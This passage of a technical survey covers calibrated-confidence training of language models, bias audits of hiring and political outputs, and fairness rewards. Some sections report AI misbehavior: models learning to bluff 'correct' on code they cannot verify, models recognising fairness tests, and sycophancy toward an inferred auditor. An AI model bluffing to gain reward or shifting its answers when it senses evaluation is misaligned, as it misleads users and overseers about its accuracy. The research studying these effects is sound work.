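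*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this effect in a model that predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29 and GRPO without the division gave 0.04, with nearly identical accuracy. Damani et al. and Tan et al. had both dropped the division. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of event forecasting, also drops it, and proves that the distortion can make forecasts underconfident as well when other scores are used or there are several possible outcomes.

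Another obstacle is that a model learns only about the confidence values it samples, so a model that almost always gives "95%" is rarely rewarded for giving "40%". In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. RLCR training on Qwen3-8B lowered the ECE but didn't raise the AUROC, because the model mostly moved between a few high values until the average was about right. Between an easier and a harder math test, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. Wang and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the model on examples that used the whole range of confidence values.

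*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reserves two tokens and uses the model's relative probability for one over the other as its confidence, instead of sampling a number. This probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly with the squared error. After training only on programming, the model had an ECE of 0.117 on math problems, compared with 0.170 for RLCR.

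In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) try to reduce the overconfidence that remains after RLCR. Their model states a confidence $c$ in its reasoning, in addition to the confidence $q$. The reward includes an extra penalty, which is $\lambda_1(q-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $\lambda_2 c^2$ if it is wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, the ECE was 0.18 on math tests, against 0.22 for RLCR, and 0.16 on other subjects, against 0.20. Accuracy on the math tests was 56.5%, close to the 56.9% from a right/wrong reward and better than RLCR's 54.8%.

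However, RL-ARC's reward is no longer proper. The penalty for wrong answers lowers $c$, and the penalty for a gap then lowers $q$ too. If both weights are 1, the best report is $p/(1 + p(1-p))$, so a model with a 70% chance of being right maximizes its reward by claiming about 58%. That helps if the model is otherwise overconfident, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident. Lee and Lee's results suggest that developers could drop the gap penalty. With only the penalty for wrong answers, which leaves the best $q$ at $p$, the ECE on other subjects was 0.15. Adding the gap penalty slightly improved accuracy and AUROC, but not the ECE.

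A developer can also correct for overconfidence without encouraging a model to misstate its confidence. Tan and colleagues designed proper rewards, some of which penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence and others the reverse. Under all of them, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence, but models trained with the rewards that were harsher on overconfidence tended to end up less overconfident than the others. However, the reward that was harshest on overconfidence also reduced accuracy on the easiest group of difficult math problems from 53% to 33%.

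### When only some answers can be checked

RLCR requires a program that can grade every answer, but for some tasks a program can grade only one kind of answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether short Python functions were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails, which a test can confirm. It could also answer "correct", which no finite set of tests can fully confirm. The model received a reward of $r$ for a confirmed failure and $b$ for any claim of "correct".

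On a buggy function, claiming "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ only if the model finds a valid input, which it does with probability $p$. Honesty therefore pays better when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of the coding models found a valid input 73.5% of the time before this training, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on code, logic puzzles, and school mathematics with the option of saying "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty collapsed, which they defined as an honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant questions.

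Honesty also survived in some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, because the model got better at honest attempts before it stopped making them. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate. On logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs with a real checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Meanwhile, the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. Honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs, although the two rewards were worth the same at the start. After a collapse on these puzzles, a probe of the model's activations could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov call the behavior bluffing.

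Making the reward for honesty as large as possible doesn't solve the problem, because models can learn to say "buggy" too readily. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models called only 45% and 52% of the working functions correct at the end of training, down from 80% and 74% before training. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept honesty at 67% or more after the reduction, while models trained with the lower reward from the start ended between 20% and 47%.

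Rewards for admitting ignorance follow the same arithmetic. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$. A model with probability $p$ of being right then earns more on average by answering only if $\lambda < p/(1-p)$. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the limit is about 2.3. With a much harsher penalty, the model learns to say "I don't know" to questions it could usually answer. This reward teaches less than RLCR because the best response depends only on whether $p$ is above a threshold. When Damani and colleagues gave half a point for abstaining, the ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.31.

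### Questions without an answer key

The same reward works, though more slowly, for questions whose answers only become known later. A forecast about an election can be scored after the vote, as in *AlphaBet*, and a prediction about a gene can be scored after a laboratory has done the experiment.

Some questions have several acceptable answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list three possible diagnoses for a patient and give a confidence for each, such as 40% for tuberculosis and 30% each for pneumonia and bronchitis. They averaged the Brier penalty over the list. The lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 from asking a single-answer RLCR model three times. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The method still needs a list of correct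 diagnoses to compare against.

If a user asks whether to leave a job, there may never be an agreed answer to use as $z$ in the formula. A developer could substitute a judge's verdict, but the model would then learn to predict the judge. Similarly, a model trained with an unreliable answer key learns to predict the key. If the key wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers, a model that is certain and always right gets the most reward by claiming 90% confidence. Tan and colleagues list errors of this kind among the limitations of their experiments.

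### Words instead of numbers

People usually say "probably" or "I think" rather than give a percentage, and a scoring rule can't be applied to "probably" until someone decides what number it stands for. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a table based on research into how people match words to probabilities. In that table, a confidence below 10% becomes "impossible". The method estimates the model's confidence in each assertion, adds the matching phrase, and fine-tunes the model on the result. This teaches the model to hedge in line with its own confidence, but that confidence may be wrong.

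Readers also disagree about what hedges mean, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents each hedge as a spread of probabilities, not a single one. Its list of hedges covers common expressions but leaves out much of the language people use to express doubt.

Training models to state their confidence in numbers may also improve the confidence they state in words. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with a Brier score on the probabilities they gave to each percentage from 0 to 100. With Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the expected calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04. When asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead, the fine-tuned models still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the alternatives did. The researchers could report only AUROC for this test, not calibration error, because nobody had defined how often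 a "medium" answer should be right.

### Calibration within groups

A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for particular users. Suppose its stated confidence is 80% for every answer, and half the questions are in English and half in Swahili. If it gets 90% of the English questions right and 70% of the Swahili ones, its overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But its stated confidence is too low for English speakers and too high for Swahili speakers. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight families of models in over 100 languages and found systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages.

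Multicalibration is the stricter standard. It requires stated probabilities to be right within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user with medical questions, who wants scores that are trustworthy for medicine, not just on average over all topics. Errors in small groups are easy to miss. If 1% of questions come from a group where confidence is 30 points too high, that group adds at most 0.3 points to the overall error. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the error of the worst group.

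In theory, a proper score solves this problem, because a model that states its true chance of being right on every question will be calibrated within any group it can recognize from the question. But RLCR's results on harder math problems show that a trained model may state the right confidence on average without adjusting it enough for each question. Adjusting the numbers after training may not help either. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) explains that standard corrections use only the stated confidence. They would adjust an 80% claim in English and one in Swahili the same way, so they couldn't fix both if the two were off by different amounts.

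Developers also have to decide which groups to check, and each group needs its own large sample at each confidence level. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a study of multicalibration at Meta, reports that practitioners often struggle to specify the groups. Its method for correcting a model's predictions doesn't require a list of protected groups, so it is easier to use when nobody knows in advance where the errors are.

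## Measuring subtle prejudice across many responses

There is no correct reference letter against which to check a model's letter for prejudice, but a researcher can request the same letter many times, changing only the name, and compare the results. This is an aggregate audit, a measurement taken from a designed sample of many responses. Economists first used the method on employers, before language models existed.

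### Matched job applications

Early hiring audits sent pairs of trained people, one White and one from a minority, to interview for the same jobs. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, list the weaknesses of this approach. No two people match in every way an employer might care about, the interviewees knew the study's purpose, and the cost kept samples small.

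Bertrand and Mullainathan instead answered over 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, assigning the names at random. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people didn't read them as Black names, even though the birth records showed a racial difference in their use.

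In one experiment, applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black-sounding names had to send about 15. No single rejection showed discrimination, because an employer who ignored a résumé with a Black-sounding name might have already filled the job. But the names were assigned to résumés at random, so differences between the résumés couldn't explain the gap in the totals.

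### From attribute to test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of experiment on 14 language models. An auditor first chooses an attribute and a way to convey it. Gao and colleagues chose race and gender, and used names to convey race. Names are realistic but imperfect signals, because they also suggest social class and a model may not associate every name with a racial group.

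The next step is to build counterfactual pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the chosen attribute. For each of about 6,000 real job postings, Gao and colleagues wrote four pairs of candidate profiles, matching education and work history within each pair, for a total of 24,024 pairs. They then asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen and allowed only "yes" or "no". They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so one response per prompt was enough. An audit of letters or advice would need several responses to each prompt and a way to score them.

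The last step is to test whether the difference could be due to chance. If a model says "yes" to both candidates in a pair, or "no" to both, the pair contributes nothing to the gap. McNemar's test therefore looks only at pairs where the decisions disagree. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

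If names had no effect, the 1,396 disagreements would split like coin tosses, with about 698 on each side and a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations too high. The four pairs for one posting aren't fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also computed a confidence interval by resampling whole postings. It ran from 1.8 to 2.4 points.

An auditor who runs many tests will get some false alarms. Testing 14 unbiased models at a 5% significance level gives about an even chance that at least one will look biased. When Gao and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the race gaps they had found in two of the models were no longer significant.

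### Sample sizes

Suppose a model approves 50% of applicants from one group and 48% from another. With the same settings as before (5% significance and 80% power), an audit that gives each group different, randomly chosen applications needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.48 \times 0.52)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

responses per group. Matched pairs can reduce this a lot. If $g$ is the gap and $d$ is the share of pairs where the two decisions disagree, the number of pairs needed is

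$$n \approx \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.842\sqrt{d - g^2}\big)^2}{g^2}$$

With $g = 0.02$ and $d = 0.04$, this comes to about 780 pairs, or 1,560 responses instead of 19,600. Pairing needs fewer responses because strong applicants get a "yes" under either name and weak ones get a "no", so most of the variation between applicants cancels out. Detecting a one-percentage-point gap with the same rate of disagreement would take about 3,100 pairs.

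Pairing helps only if the two responses usually agree. If a model's decisions were so random that half of all pairs disagreed, the formula would give about 9,800 pairs, and pairing would not reduce the number of responses needed. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5's decisions disagreed in 5.8% of pairs. Open-ended responses vary much more from one sample to the next, so audits of letters and advice benefit less from pairing.

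### Equal averages and equal treatment

Group disparity is the difference between the average outcomes of two groups. If $s$ is the score a response gets, such as 1 for an approval, the disparity between groups $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid B]$$

Demographic parity requires this to be zero, or close to it. Counterfactual fairness is about individuals, and requires that a person would have had the same chance of each outcome if they had belonged to another group. For language models, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, express the idea with two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in their demographic wording:

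$$p(h \mid x) \approx p(h \mid x') \quad \text{for every behavior } h$$

Here $h$ covers a response's advice, assumptions and tone, but not its exact words. The two prompts need only produce the same kinds of response about equally often.

A model can satisfy demographic parity and still treat individuals unfairly. Suppose it always prefers Mark to Maria for sales jobs and Maria to Mark for clerical jobs. Every decision then depends on the name, but if there are equally many jobs of each kind, Mark and Maria have equal approval rates and McNemar's test detects no difference.

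Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a less clear-cut version of this in résumé summaries. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, with each résumé appearing under eight names that signaled different combinations of race and gender. Three sentences of each summary stated facts from the résumé, and a fourth assessed the applicant's fit for the job. Two of the models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, then scored the applicants from 1 to 10 as hiring judges.

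When the judges read the résumés themselves, some groups scored higher than others on average, but these differences were negligible when the judges read only the evaluative sentence. However, individual applicants' scores then depended more on which name the summary had been written for. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of applicants whose scores differed by at least two points across the eight names rose from 5.4% to 14.0%. With Gemma, it rose from 8.1% to 20.6%. An audit of group averages alone would have made the evaluative sentences look like an improvement.

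Some of this instability has little to do with names. A model can write a different summary when it runs again with the same name, so eight summaries of one résumé would get somewhat different scores anyway. To separate the two effects, Nghiem and colleagues compared how much the wording of summaries changed across names and across repeated runs. Name changes caused more large shifts than reruns did in the three open models, but hardly more in GPT-4o-mini. Between 72% and 88% of the cases that shifted sharply when the name changed also shifted sharply on a rerun, so name changes mostly affected cases that were already unstable. Nghiem and colleagues argue that such arbitrariness harms applicants even if it favors no group, which is a reasonable objection to a hiring system but a separate problem from prejudice.

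A model that ignores every demographic cue passes any name-swapping test, but it can still serve groups unequally if they ask different questions. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for this in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, using occupations as the groups. Eight reward models scored expert-written abstracts from eight academic fields, and all eight gave some fields significantly higher average scores than others. This shows unfairness only if the abstracts were equally good in every field, which Song and colleagues assumed.

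Name swaps also miss cues elsewhere in the text. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that models could infer applicants' ethnic and cultural backgrounds from résumés without names, though it notes that this alone doesn't show an effect on hiring.

### DiscrimEval and first-person fairness

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) introduced DiscrimEval, an early large audit of language models. They used a model to help write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts.

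The researchers read the probability $p$ that the model gave to "yes" instead of collecting answers. This is much more efficient, because a change from 50% to 48% can be seen directly rather than estimated from thousands of answers. They converted $p$ to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and defined a group's discrimination score as its average difference in log odds from a 60-year-old White man. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

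Claude 2 favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't White, and disfavored people over 60. The racial differences were smaller when a name suggested the person's race than when the prompt stated it. Adding a reminder that discrimination was illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographics, lowered the average score to about 0.15 and left most decisions similar.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI studied "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the user in the conversation, because most people don't use chatbots to make decisions about others, such as who gets a visa. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. In one example from a public dataset, the user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical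 and computer engineering. A model that suggested teaching projects to women and engineering projects to men would be following a stereotype.

One such pair doesn't prove prejudice, because it can arise by chance. If the model picks each meaning half the time regardless of the name, a quarter of pairs will match the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the forward rate, which gives zero in this case. They used another language model as the rater. When they told the rater which response went to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, so they hid the groups and had it predict which response went to which group.

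The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% across random English prompts, but it varied widely between tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5's rate was above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The rater agreed closely with people on gender but less well on race, so the results on race are less certain.

### What audits of recent models find

In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favored White-sounding names. The 13 later models either showed no significant racial gap or favored Black-sounding names, with a small Llama model showing the largest gap, 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The later models with a significant gender gap all favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

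Newer models show even smaller differences between groups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black- and White-sounding names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded a gap larger than about half a point. That rules out a gap as large as GPT-3.5's on this test.

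A null result is convincing only if the audit could have found a real effect. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in some of the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. Their audit also can't rule out prejudice triggered by dialect or photographs.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the design of an audit can affect the results as much as the names do. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a position in the rankings, at least as large as any demographic effect on the same measure. When four applications differed only in the name, the models always ranked them as tied, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just reflect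 the identical qualifications. Because a test that always produces ties can't reveal a preference, the researchers relied on lists of applicants of varying quality, with each race appearing equally often at each level. The models described these lists as fairness tests only 2% of the time.

Even a careful audit can produce a false result. In one extra test, applicants with Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but those names had been attached to weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference was only 0.01 points.

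### Political slant

For political bias, the natural counterfactual pair is a request from each side. Anthropic compares such requests using a method called Paired Prompts. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, then to argue that the law weakens it. A model that writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other isn't even-handed, though either answer could look fine alone.

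OpenAI instead looks for specific faults in each response, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or dismissing the user's view. The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models* describes a test of 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed political bias. The estimate covers only faults that a grader can see in a single response, so it could miss a consistent difference in how much effort the model makes for each side.

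The choice of grader can also change the result. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but hadn't done what the user asked. Anthropic's own grader did not rate those pairs as even-handed.

Many academic studies use the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that models land on the libertarian left, but that they give much the same answers when told to be centrists. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that such results partly reflect the model's inference about who is asking, because its answers shift when the prompt hints at the asker's politics. The questionnaire is also unbalanced, since someone who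 mildly agreed with every statement would score slightly right of center.

### Fixed choices and open-ended responses

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but a model can pass them and still treat groups differently when it writes freely. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports little or no average bias when models matched candidates to a clear job description. When the same models invented names for people in various occupations, they mostly chose women's names for obstetricians and gynecologists but rarely for orthopedic surgeons.

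Demir and colleagues found a similar split when they tried to train a small model to treat groups alike. One of their methods pushed the model toward the same next-word probabilities under both prompts. This worked well on fixed-choice tests, including DiscrimEval, but much less well on open-ended responses. The responses to the two prompts began alike and then diverged, and the model inserted short remarks about the person's race or gender.

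Three AI judges scored the open-ended responses by rating whether the advice, tone and assumed ability would have been the same for another group, and whether the response made unnecessary remarks about demographics. Each judge saw one response and had to imagine what someone from another group would have received. This works for an uncalled-for comment about someone's race, but not for a bias like the one in Maria's letter, which is visible only when responses are compared.

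### When a difference is warranted

An audit can measure a difference but can't determine whether it is unfair. If a user asks for notable female filmmakers, the model should obviously give different names than it would for male filmmakers. Demir and colleagues therefore sorted 2,582 counterfactual pairs into three classes:

| Label | What the model should do | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
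| Invariant | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or White user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Use the demographic information | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

An AI model labeled a pair dependent if the attribute changed the content of a correct answer, for example by affecting a medical risk or making one version of the question factually impossible. The model followed a policy the researchers developed with domain experts.

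People will disagree about some of these labels. Suppose a woman asks how to negotiate a raise. One person might want her to get exactly the advice a man would get, while another might think good advice should mention how employers react to women who negotiate. The first would label the pair invariant and the second dependent, even if they agreed on every fact about the model's responses. Eloundou and colleagues describe a similar dispute about names. A chatbot can't reliably infer someone's background from a name, which is a reason to ignore the name, but a model that adapts to its users might serve some of them better.

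Researchers also disagree about whether differences that favor disadvantaged groups are unfair. Gao and colleagues consider a hiring gap unfair in either direction. Tamkin and colleagues leave the question open because people and governments disagree about affirmative action. They present their prompts as a way to adjust the size of the difference.

Demir and colleagues accept that others could dispute their labels. They plan to release the prompt pairs but not their scoring rubrics, to avoid acting as the authority on which questions deserve the same answer. The choice of labels greatly affects what an audit counts as a fault. Under their labels, a difference in treatment is a fault in 67% of the pairs, but an auditor who labeled the agnostic pairs invariant would raise that to 85%.

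## Turning a measured group difference into a reward for each response

Suppose an audit finds that a model calls Mark brilliant in 75% of his reference letters and Maria brilliant in 25% of hers. GRPO can't use that finding directly because it needs a reward for each letter. A fixed score for the word "brilliant" won't work, since the expected reward would be linear in the policy's probabilities and couldn't favor a mixture over both extremes. The reward has to change with how often the model currently writes each kind of letter. Researchers derive such rewards by defining the aggregate quantity they want to reduce, then calculating how each response affects it.

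### Distributional control

Khalifa and colleagues worked out an early version of this in 2020. They started from a GPT-2 model that wrote short biographies, of which only 7.4% were about women, and they wanted to raise that share to half. They expressed the goal as a moment constraint, which fixes the average of some feature of the text. The feature $\phi(x)$ is 1 if biography $x$ is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and its average must be 0.5.

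Many distributions meet this constraint, including one that alternates between two memorized biographies. Khalifa and colleagues therefore asked for the distribution that meets it while staying as close as possible to the starting model $a$, as measured by KL divergence. There is exactly one:

$$p(x) \propto a(x)\, e^{\lambda \phi(x)}$$

Every biography of a woman becomes more likely by the same factor, $e^\lambda$, relative to every biography of a man. The relative probabilities within each group don't change, so the writing should be as good as before.

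The right $\lambda$ depends on the starting model. The odds of a biography being about a woman start at 7.4 to 92.6, so making them even requires multiplying them by 92.6/7.4, or about 12.5, which means $\lambda \approx 2.5$. If 30% of the starting model's biographies had been about women, multiplying the odds by 2.3 would have been enough, and multiplying them by 12.5 would have raised the share to 84%. With several constraints, the $\lambda$s can't be calculated this directly. Khalifa and colleagues instead sampled many texts from the starting model, weighted each by $e^{\lambda \phi(x)}$, and adjusted the $\lambda$s until the weighted averages matched the targets.

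This formula is closely related to ordinary RLHF. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the distribution $a(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, up to a constant. With $\beta = 0.1$, a fixed reward of about 0.25 for each biography of a woman would therefore give an even split at the optimum. So a fixed reward can produce a chosen mixture if there is a KL penalty and the developer calculates the reward from the starting model's rates, but the calculation stops being correct once another reward shifts the mixture.

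The formula describes the desired distribution, but a model still has to learn it. In the experiment, the share of biographies about women rose only to about 36%. When Khalifa and colleagues set four targets for professions at once, the model came close to the 10% targets for business and sports but reached only about 20% for science, where the target was 40%.

Go and colleagues applied the same approach to a difference between groups. A classifier gave GPT-2's sentences about Muslims an average "regard" score of 0.385, compared with 0.568 for sentences about Christians. The researchers used the Christian average as the target for sentences about Muslims, and training raised the ratio of the Muslim average to the Christian average from 0.68 to about 0.80.

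### A general rule for assigning credit

In MaD-RL, Kulkarni and colleagues compute the reward from the model's current behavior, so they don't need to find a $\lambda$ in advance. A program sorts each response into a category $z$, such as the language of a math solution. Let $P(z)$ be the probability that the policy currently gives to that category, $P^*(z)$ the target, and $D$ any measure of the distance between the two distributions. By the chain rule, a small change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ changes the distance by

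$$\nabla_\theta D = \sum_z \frac{\partial D}{\partial P(z)}\, \nabla_\theta P(z)$$

The probability of a category is the total probability of the responses in it. Its gradient can therefore be written as an average over sampled responses, in which only the responses in that category count:

$$\nabla_\theta P(z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is in } z\}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

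Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$-\nabla_\theta D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[-\frac{\partial D}{\partial P(z_y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $z_y$ is the category of response $y$. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same expression, with the reward in place of the derivative. So the reward for a response is

$$R(z) = -\frac{\partial D}{\partial P(z)} + \text{constant}$$

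A response gets a high reward if the distance to the target would shrink quickly as its category became more common. The constant is the same for every category, and it does not change the average update because the probabilities always sum to 1.

The simplest choice for $D$ is half the sum of the squared differences, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_z (P(z) - P^*(z))^2$. The reward is then $P^*(z) - P(z)$. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a prompt, 12 of type A and 4 of type B, and the target is an even split. The estimated probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so each A response earns 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and each B response earns 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. If the next 16 responses contained 4 As and 12 Bs, an identical A response would earn +0.25.

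Other distances give rewards with the same signs but different sizes:

| Distance | Reward | Each of 12 As | Each of 4 Bs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared distance | $P^* - P$ | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \Vert P)$ | $P^*/P - 1$ | −0.33 | +1.00 |
| Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert P^*)$ | $\ln P^* - \ln P$ | −0.41 | +0.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{P^* + P}{2P}$ | −0.09 | +0.20 |

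The forward KL reward grows without limit as a wanted category becomes rare, while the squared-distance reward can never exceed the target share.

In standard GRPO, much of this difference disappears when there are only two categories and no other reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so every row of the table gives an A an advantage of −0.58 and a B an advantage of +1.73. A balanced policy will often produce a group with 9 As and 7 Bs, where the advantages are −0.88 for an A and +1.13 for a B. The normalization removes the information about how far the policy is from its target. The choice of distance matters more when there are several categories or when developers add the distributional reward to another one.

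Kulkarni and colleagues did both. They used five languages and made the distributional reward 10% to 45% of the total, with correctness as the rest. Rewarding correctness alone concentrated the math solutions in one language. With the distributional reward added, all four distances kept the split among the five languages close to even. The distances differed more when the target excluded two languages and divided the responses evenly among the other three. With that target, reverse KL came much closer than squared distance on programming problems, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.006 compared with 0.095.

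This control reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. On grade-school math, for example, typical accuracy was 80% to 84%, down from about 87%. Some loss was to be expected in programming, because the targets moved solutions away from Python and C++, the model's strongest languages.

Developers also have to decide whether the mixture should appear within each prompt or only across many prompts. Kulkarni and colleagues counted categories separately for each prompt, so a model had to vary its language on every problem. Their method can also pool the counts over many prompts. A model that solved half the problems only in Chinese and the other half only in Spanish would meet a pooled target of 50% each but miss that target on every individual problem.

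### Reward Expectation Matching

People may disagree about what share of reference letters should mention brilliance but may agree that the share should be the same for Mark and Maria. If $g$ is Mark's share minus Maria's, the same rule uses the derivative of $\frac{1}{2}g^2$ to give each letter that mentions brilliance a reward of $-g$ if it is for Mark and $+g$ if it is for Maria. With shares of 75% for Mark and 25% for Maria, those rewards are −0.5 and +0.5.

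This requires a classifier for brilliance, and others for warmth, assumed competence and anything else that might differ. Demir and colleagues avoid listing such traits by comparing the scores that an ordinary reward model gives to the responses. Their method, Reward Expectation Matching, uses counterfactual pairs of prompts, $x$ and $x'$. Let $\mu$ be the average score of the responses to $x$, and $\mu'$ the average for $x'$. The method minimizes half the squared gap:

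$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2, \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = (\mu - \mu')\nabla_\theta \mu - (\mu - \mu')\nabla_\theta \mu'$$

The gradient of a group's average score is the standard policy gradient from reinforcement learning, $\nabla_\theta \mu = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)]$. Each response's weight is therefore the gap between the groups' averages times the response's own score, with a minus sign for the group with the higher average.

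The algorithm must estimate the gap from the same 16 responses that it is about to reward. If a response counted toward its own group's average, an unusually high score would raise both the estimated gap and the response's own weight, and their product would be biased. Demir and colleagues therefore use a leave-one-out mean, $\bar r_{-i}$, which is the average of the other 15 scores. They also measure each score relative to that mean, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The training reward for response $i$ to prompt $x$ is then

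$$A_i - \alpha\,(\bar r_{-i} - \bar r')(r_i - \bar r_{-i})$$

where $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, $\bar r'$ is the average score for the other prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Responses to $x'$ get the mirror image, with their own leave-one-out means.

Suppose Mark's other letters average 3 points, Maria's average 2, and $\alpha = 0.1$. A letter for Mark that scores 5 loses 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 in reward, because the gap between the two averages is 1 and the letter is 2 points above Mark's average. A letter for Mark that scores 1 gains 0.2, as does a letter for Maria that scores 4.

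### Scores under different prompts

A flaw in the method is that scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so nothing in their training prevents them from scoring everything a little higher for one prompt than for another. Demir and colleagues tested this by giving a reward model identical responses under both versions of a prompt. The scores averaged 0.243 points higher when the prompt described a White person instead of a Black one, and 0.236 higher for a man instead of a woman.

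Most of this shift is harmless in ordinary GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt, but it would distort Reward Expectation Matching. If a model already wrote identical responses for men and women, the method would measure a gap of about 0.24 and train the model to close it by making the responses differ.

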